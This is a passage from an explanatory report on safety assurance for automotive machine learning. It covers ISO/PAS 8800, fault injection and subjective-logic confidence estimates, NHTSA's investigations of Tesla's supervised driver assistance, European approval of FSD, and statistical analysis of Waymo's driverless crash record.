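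They tried the last of these on the battery estimator. The network reads the previous 300 values of voltage, current and temperature, each scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as a 64-bit number. In each experiment, the team fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. They tested both values for 62 bits of each input, for a total of 372 faults.

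Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The most damaging faults were in the exponent bits, which set a number's order of magnitude. Fixing bits 3 to 10 at 1 had no effect because they were already 1. Fixing bit 11 at 1 in the voltage distorted the estimates mainly when the battery was below about 44% charge. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect from the input data alone.

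The way the numbers are encoded determines which faults a simple check could catch. Fixing bit 12 at 1 doubles any value between 0.5 and 1, and fixing bit 11 at 1 quadruples any value between 0.25 and 0.5. The results are all at least 1, the upper limit of the permitted range, so a range check would catch nearly all of them. But if bit 11 is fixed at 0, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which looks normal. To catch that fault, a program would have to detect the sudden jump or compare the value with another sensor's reading.

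The monitor also relies on voltage and temperature, so a fault in a sensor it shares with the network could cause errors in both. Skoglund and colleagues leave the evaluation of the monitor to future work. They measured how far each fault moved the estimate but not how accurate the estimate was without faults, so the experiment is evidence about robustness only.

### Analysing the errors that tests find

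When a test fails, developers have to evaluate the risk, look for the root cause and choose a remedy. Suppose the network underestimates the charge of a cold battery by 15 percentage points. The cause may be a lack of winter data, in which case the developers need to collect some. But more data alone would not solve the problem if nobody wrote a requirement for cold batteries, or if 300 past values cover too short a period to capture slow cooling.

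This work resembles conventional safety analysis, and engineers can reuse methods such as fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. In conventional software, however, a programmer can usually point to the faulty line of code and show that the correction works, whereas a plausible cause of a neural network's error often remains a hypothesis. If the suspected cause is a lack of winter data, retraining with such data tests that hypothesis only partly, because retraining can change other behaviour as well.

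### Building the assurance argument

The developers bring the requirements, tests and analyses together in an assurance argument. ISO covers this argument before requirements and data, which makes sense because developers who plan the argument early know what evidence to collect. An annex gives an example of how to structure the argument.

The August 2024 draft of this annex also included "assurance claim points", which mark places in an argument where the author adds a further argument for having confidence in an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. For example, the claim "the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians" may rest on a test report. At an assurance claim point, the author can then argue that the labels are correct and that the test images resemble the streets where people will drive. Writing these arguments down is useful, but it does not show how much a weak argument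 should reduce confidence in the 99.5% figure.

### How 99.5% becomes 98.76%

One way to calculate such a reduction is subjective logic, which Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use to evaluate safety requirements for learned functions. In an invented example, a detector with a target detection rate of 99% passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. Somebody checks 1,000 of the labels and finds three wrong. Only the supplier vouches that the data are representative.

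Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. It can therefore distinguish a system that failed half of a thousand tests from one that has never been tested. Both cases suggest a 50% chance of success, but only the first provides evidence for that estimate.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. With r successes and s failures,

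belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight that represents the initial lack of knowledge. This weight has a large effect after five tests but almost none after 40,000. The single expected rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, because the method treats success and failure as equally likely when there is no evidence.

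The next step, called trust discounting, multiplies both the belief and the disbelief from the tests by the belief that the labels are right, and assigns the rest of the total to uncertainty. Doubts about the labels therefore make the test results less certain but do not turn successes into failures. Similarly, if a colleague you only partly trust says a bridge is safe, you are less sure of its safety than if you trusted them fully, but you do not conclude that it is unsafe. The method then repeats the calculation for the claim that the data are representative.

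Someone has to choose a degree of belief in the supplier's assurance because, unlike the label check, it comes with no counts of successes and failures. With an assumed belief of 0.99, Herd and Burton's formulas give an adjusted detection rate of 98.76%.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
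| Plus the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Plus the supplier's word | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

For the second row, 997 of the 1,000 labels were right, so the belief in the labels is 997/1,002, or 0.9950. Multiplying this by the belief from the tests gives 0.9950 × 0.9950 = 0.9900. The disbelief hardly changes, and the uncertainty rises to about 0.005. For the third row, both are multiplied by 0.99.

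The lower bound falls much further than the expected rate, and the label check alone pushes it below the 99% target. The final uncertainty is as large as after only about 130 fully trusted tests. Running 400,000 tests instead of 40,000, with the same share of passes, would leave the adjusted rate at 98.76%. But if an independent audit justified raising the belief that the data are representative from 0.99 to 0.999, the rate would rise to 99.2%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for the audit before adding more images from the same supplier.

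Herd and Burton found a similar effect with a real network for traffic signs, which recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. The lower end of the 95% interval was 95.6% when they accounted only for the small number of signs, and 94% when they also accounted for how well the network's confidence scores matched its results. They then assumed different values for how much of the operational design domain the data covered. The lower end was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

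### How far to trust the adjusted figure

The adjusted rate has two decimal places but depends on much less precise judgements. The belief of 0.99 in a supplier's statement is not based on a count of successes and failures, and adding half the uncertainty is a convention. If the developers counted all the uncertainty as failure, the rate in the example would be 98.0%, and if they counted it all as success, 99.5%. For a safety argument, the lower confidence bound is more useful than the expected rate, but it depends on the same assumptions.

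The evidence may also overlap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines opinions as independent only if they share no sources of evidence. If the same supplier both labelled the images and vouched that they were representative, that supplier's carelessness could explain both problems, and treating the two doubts as independent might give the wrong result.

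Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and want further studies of how well the distributions match the real statistical uncertainty. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) quotes two critics of quantitative methods, Graydon and Holloway, who concluded that these methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into use. That seems right for the exact numbers, but the calculation is still useful for showing which doubt reduces confidence the most, and it makes a claim of 99.5% from supplier data harder to defend without an explanation.

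### Monitoring in use

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 continues after the cars are on the road and includes collecting field data, evaluating new risks and regularly re-evaluating the assurance argument. Developers who retrain the model must validate it again and obtain new approval before releasing it.

Confidence can also change while a system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, or 95.66%. Its formulas convert this result into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The method then increases the uncertainty to account for doubts about the dataset's quality, and updates the resulting opinion during operation.

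Such updates need evidence that a car may not have. A car cannot directly count the pedestrians it fails to detect. Another sensor or a driver's sudden braking may reveal some of them. Otherwise, the data look the same as if no pedestrian had been there, so a long period without recorded misses may partly reflect poor monitoring.

### What developers still have to decide

ISO/PAS 8800 specifies which questions developers have to answer and which records they must produce. It covers training data, so developers can no longer claim that no automotive document does. They still largely decide for themselves how good a model has to be.

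The clearest gap in ISO/PAS 8800 is in setting performance thresholds. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. ISO 21448 leaves the same step open. A company could therefore follow the whole ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle and still start from an arbitrary target, as SMIRK's developers did with 93%.

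Whether the data is sufficient is also a matter of judgement. Developers can show that a dataset meets its requirements, but they cannot prove that they thought of every relevant requirement. Counting images does not settle the question either, as the supplier example shows. An outside assessor will probably have to ask how the developers searched for gaps and when they decided to stop.

Learning in the field is manageable if the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model centrally and releases an approved update to the fleet, though developers still have to decide how much retesting a small change requires. A model that adjusted its own weights during every trip would be much harder to manage this way, because each car would soon have a different version and each change would need new approval. For now, the only practical choice seems to be to limit such learning to narrow, bounded adjustments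 or avoid it altogether.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has little on value alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people intend. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) identifies only a few short sections on it.

### The planned successor

ISO already lists the specification as due for revision. The successor will be a series of documents, starting with ISO 8800-1 on definitions and concepts, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. ISO plans to publish this first part as a full International Standard and scheduled the project's registration for 7 October 2026. Work on a technical report about applying the present specification to automotive use cases began on 2 June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Worked examples might help developers more than more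 definitions would, especially if they show how a company derived its model's threshold from an acceptable injury rate.

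## Tesla's driver assistance, whose safety rests on a supervising driver

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves manufacturers to decide how good a learned component has to be. At SAE Level 2 they can set a fairly low requirement, because the driver is supposed to notice the component's mistakes and correct them in time. Tesla sells two systems that depend on a supervising driver. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route through city streets, turning and changing lanes by itself. Despite its name, FSD is also a Level 2 system.

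### Four claims about the driver

The main claim for a Level 2 system is that the car and its driver together are acceptably safe, although the system alone is not. It depends on four sub-claims about the moment when the system makes a dangerous mistake:

1. The driver is watching the road.
2. The driver knows what the system cannot do and which of its functions are on.
3. The driver recognises the mistake.
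4. Enough time remains to correct it.

The driver prevents a crash only if all four claims hold, so small weaknesses add up. In a hypothetical example, the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km, and each claim holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold. The driver then catches 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the mistakes, and the car crashes about every 2,900 km. To reach one crash per million kilometres, the driver could miss only one mistake in 1,000, so each claim would have to hold about 99.975% of the time. A controllability rating under ISO 26262 reduces all four claims to a single class.

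### What 956 crashes showed about drivers

The American regulator NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, to find out whether Autopilot undermines the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the result. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the crash counts:

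| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
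| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups. For 109 of the frontal collisions, it could determine how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only eight. The fourth claim therefore held in most of these crashes, but the drivers did not use the time. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In one March 2023 crash, a Model Y at highway speed hit a minor who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the pedestrian.

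These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time. Passing the checks was therefore poor evidence for the first claim.

The unintended overrides concern the second claim. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer kept its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Other manufacturers' systems paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from steering, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely, and called the result a "critical safety gap".

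Crash files leave out the mistakes that drivers correct in time. The 82% figure for late or missing braking covers only crashes, and the share among all of Autopilot's mistakes could be far lower. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device. The agency instead relied on the circumstances of the crashes, which are enough to identify a defect in how Autopilot keeps drivers engaged, but not to determine whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

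### A recall that had to change people's behaviour

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, which covered every model with Autopilot. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but wrote in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the software update:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
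| Drivers do not know which functions are on | An optional setting makes an unintended override cancel the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers lose attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
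| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a query into whether this remedy was adequate. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including crashes of all three earlier types. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The testers found that a driver could reverse it even while driving. In a Fortune article (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated vehicle safety, doubted that much analysis supported the claim that the changes would improve safety.

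Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because there could have been more without it. NHTSA was right to ask Tesla for the weekly distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. A dependability argument for the remedy should have included that prediction from the start. Installing an update is usually enough to fix a programming error, but this defect lay in how drivers behaved, so their behavior also had to change.

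### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Florida reached a similar view of shared responsibility in August 2025. In 2019, a Model S on Autopilot had killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and that the company has to pay about $243 million. Tesla announced an appeal after the trial. In February 2026, the federal trial court, not an appeals court, upheld the verdict.

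The verdict weakens a common step in arguments for Level 2 systems, which is that a manufacturer can deal with the foreseeable risk of inattention by telling drivers in the manual to pay attention. The driver's inattention was not in doubt, and the jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible. However, the percentage of responsibility the jury assigned is not an engineering measurement, and the crash involved a much older version of Autopilot.

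### Full Self-Driving when the cameras see badly

FSD perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software that alerts the driver when the cameras' view deteriorates. This alert supports the second and third claims, because a driver can see fog but can't tell how much of the road the car's software still recognises in it.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. In several, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects the drivers did not know that FSD had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla concluded that an update it began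 developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million cars. In July, it asked Tesla about, among other things, an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Under ISO 21448, glare is a triggering condition that exposes two functional insufficiencies at once. The cameras miss the vehicle ahead, and the software meant to detect poor visibility misses the glare. FSD senses the road only with cameras, so both functions probably depend on the same images. The alert is therefore most likely to fail when the cameras have missed a vehicle and the driver needs to react.

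In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, covering 2.88 million cars. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six cases, a Tesla on FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. These cases are a good test of the fourth claim, because even an attentive driver may have very little time to intervene. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react and 14 metres to brake has to decide about 28 metres before the stop line. If the car normally starts braking 40 metres before the line, the driver has 12 metres, or less than a second, to realise that it won't. A cautious driver would brake earlier, but would then be doing much of the braking that the system is meant to do.

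Electrek counts a third federal inquiry, into how Tesla reports crashes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed to the authorities that driver assistance was on but redacted details. Outsiders can therefore learn that the supervising driver failed as a safeguard, but they often cannot learn why.

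### Why a better system can get a worse supervisor

Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera to check the driver's face and eyes. According to its owner's manual, this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Better cameras could solve some of these problems, but they would still measure only where a driver is looking.

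The test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) shows why that may not be enough. Drivers supervised a very reliable assistance system for about 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, to which the system did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The first claim therefore held for these drivers, but the third did not.

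Familiarity can also weaken the first claim. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, those who had a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. This group had only about ten drivers. A driver who has seen the car handle a situation correctly 1,000 times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and a more reliable system provides more of this experience. Neither study compared a more reliable system with a less reliable one, so they support the explanation but don't measure the size of the effect.

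In a hypothetical example, a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one mistake in 100, so the car crashes every 100,000 km. If engineers cut the system's mistakes to one every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, the car crashes every 50,000 km, twice as often as before. The tenfold improvement helps only if the share of missed mistakes rises less than tenfold. A manufacturer therefore has to remeasure how well drivers supervise the system after each major software improvement.

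### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets minimum requirements for the type approval of Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. According to its introduction, drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time.

For this reason, the system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a disengaged driver and stop the car if they still do not respond. UNECE concedes that the monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The drivers who hit the object they were looking at were disengaged in this way.

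Manufacturers must also declare the system's boundaries, meaning the measurable conditions in which it is designed to assist the driver. The regulation allows for a system failing to recognise some environmental conditions and relies on the driver for these. The wording of each requirement indicates how strictly it applies. "Shall" means that the system must always meet the requirement, while "shall aim to" means that it should generally do so but may not in some circumstances. "Shall be designed to" applies where an authority can judge the design more easily than the performance. "Shall aim to" suits learned components quite well, but it does not specify how often a system may fail.

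The regulation's introduction and definitions do not mention machine learning or training data, and UNECE describes the rules as technologically neutral. Authorities assess a system by auditing the manufacturer's documents, testing the car on tracks and public roads, and requiring the manufacturer to monitor cars in use. A software identification number shows which version an approval covers. This helps when a manufacturer retrains a network, but the number contains no information about the training data.

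Monitoring cars in use depends on what counts as a "safety-critical occurrence". The regulation's definition covers collisions that injure someone who then needs medical help, or that set off airbags or similar devices, if the system is on during the collision. "On" includes standby, so a crash still counts if the driver briefly overrides the system. But if the driver switches the system off completely two seconds before the impact, the crash seems to fall outside the definition. In its FSD investigation, NHTSA counts every crash in which the system was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. That rule is better for testing supervision, because an assessor needs to know about crashes in which the driver tried to take over and failed.

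### The Dutch approval and the European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, argues in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* that the system's functions seem to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation No. 171. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

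Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) lists 12 countries that already allow Tesla's system, which together have about 29% of the EU's population. German support would raise that share to about 47%, still not enough for EU approval. The responsible committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first. If the member states reject the application, the national approvals would lapse.

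Some of the negotiations bear directly on the four claims. Germany's transport ministry objected to the name, and Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which should give buyers a more accurate idea of its limits. Sweden wanted Tesla to remove a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, Tesla agreed with Germany to reduce the maximum excess from 50% to 10%. This compromise gives drivers much more room to correct a mistake, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it needs at the limit, while a car at 10% over needs 1.21 times.

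RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, a much fairer comparison than with all cars on the road. But the result depends on who supervised the test cars, since trained testers would probably catch more mistakes than ordinary owners. RDW first called the system safer than other driver assistance because of its strict driver monitoring. After questions in parliament, it wrote "at least as safe". RDW has not published the data, and its general manager said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

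RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km with the system in the first months "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define "relevant". In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 130 million km of driving, so drivers without assistance would probably also have covered 24 million km without a death. The average was only about 600 km per car, so many owners had probably not used the system long enough to become complacent. RDW's decision to require monthly instead of annual reports is more reassuring than the distance driven.

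### Whether supervised driving still prevents crashes

Supporters of supervised driving can accept all of these weaknesses and still defend it. Human drivers without assistance also look at their phones, fall asleep and run red lights. If the system prevents enough of the crashes this causes, it could have a positive risk balance even with imperfect supervision. Crash files alone are not enough to refute this argument, because they do not record the crashes that the system prevented.

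Tesla's own figures do not establish it, however. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* reports that Tesla told Swedish regulators in a presentation that cars on FSD travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but the national rate it used included much milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with an older national fleet that has fewer safety features. The presentation's estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives assumed that Teslas replaced every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles.

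NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. If one side of a comparison counted only those crashes and the other counted every police-reported crash, the difference in severity alone would make two equally safe cars appear to differ by a factor of 5.6. Tesla's comparison was probably less lopsided, since Electrek (2026) reports that Reuters put the distortion at a factor of three. Dividing the sevenfold claim by three would leave a factor of about 2.3, before any correction for the age of the cars or the roads on which people use FSD. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters asked considered the figures misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

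The benefit may also come from other equipment. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* questions whether assisted driving adds anything to the emergency braking and lane departure prevention that new European cars must already have. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks for independent evidence that the system improves safety and does not introduce new risks.

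NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would supply the distances needed for a fair crash rate. But a comparison between driving with and without FSD would still favour the system if owners switch it on mainly on easy roads. It would be better to compare all crashes of the same severity, whether or not FSD was on, between cars that have access to it and otherwise identical cars that do not. European countries have approved FSD at different times, so researchers could compare the same models between countries and before and after each approval.

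Such a study would need a lot of driving. Suppose comparable cars without FSD have one airbag crash every 2 million km, and access to FSD reduces the rate by 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the comparison group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 350 crashes

or 700 million km, and the group with FSD must drive as far. If owners use the system for only half their driving, the overall reduction might shrink to 10%, and each group would need about 3 billion km. At 12,000 km a year per car, the 40,000 Dutch cars would take about six years to cover that distance, so regulators would do well to pool the data from all 12 countries.

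## Waymo's crash record as evidence of safety

The crash rate of a Level 2 car depends on both the system and the supervising driver. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their crash rate is much more direct evidence about the driving system. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and runs its ride service at SAE Level 4. Its published record covers 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Whether that is enough evidence depends on the claim that the dependability argument has to support.

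### The distance a claim needs

Suppose crashes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no larger than 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost 3, so a car has to drive about three times its target average distance between collisions without having one. For a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, that is about 11.5 million km. (The published figure is 11.6 million, probably because of rounding.) If the car has one collision along the way, the condition becomes e^(−λn)(1 + λn) ≤ 0.05, and the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

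Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were worse than the target, a test this long would pass without an event at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car meets the target.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers' rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths, before the difference became statistically significant.

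Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives two reasons why some questions can be answered with fewer miles of driving: minor crashes happen more often than severe ones, and a large difference shows up sooner than a small one. Both make it easier for Waymo to show a safety benefit.

### The results through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table follow from the published differences.

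| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance alone cannot explain the reduction in the last row, even though it is based on a count of only three. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the estimate for human drivers is right.

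The method comes from two studies in a peer-reviewed journal, both by teams at Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles through October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's injury crash rate is now 0.67 per million miles. The increase doesn't show that the cars have got worse since 2023, because the earlier rate was based on about three crashes, a count compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 1.2.

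### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

The benchmark for human drivers starts with police crash records and state mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeway driving from both the benchmark and its own figures. It then makes several corrections that can change the result considerably.

Waymo calculates crash rates by counting the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate as each of those cars, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

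Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its own cars drive most. It cannot yet adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

American drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the injury-crash rate for human drivers. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction.

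The correction for place is more doubtful. Across the five areas, Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would still be large, at about 73%.

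An outside study suggests how much these choices matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68%. In San Francisco, that reduction was only 35%, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures can both be right because they cover different crashes and years, but Waymo's heavier weighting of dense districts may also explain part of the gap.

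The age of the human-driven cars matters much less. Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving were flawed partly because they used an older national fleet for comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance claims that show the effect of this choice for Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

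A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and is sometimes empty, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no more safely than a human. But this does not affect whether airbags open, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82%.

### Which crashes remain

| Injury crashes by type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
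| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and in most of the rear-end crashes a human driver probably ran into the robotaxi. In the 6.1 million miles of supervised driving that Waymo analysed in 2020, its system struck a vehicle ahead only once, in a simulation of what would have happened had the supervisor not taken over. A car cannot fully prevent others from hitting it, but it can make such crashes more likely by braking unexpectedly, so the number of rear-end crashes is still relevant to an argument about the system's behaviour.

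For some crash types, the data cannot yet support a conclusion. Human drivers would have had about 13 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, and Waymo had nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks this pattern without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies with the mix among human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they must make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and the reports show that they do. This method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but an error in Waymo's mileage would not affect it.

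### What the record supports about deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the fleet would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles that the formula requires. The requirement rises to 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. These figures are a rough guide, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, where the pattern of fatal crashes is different.

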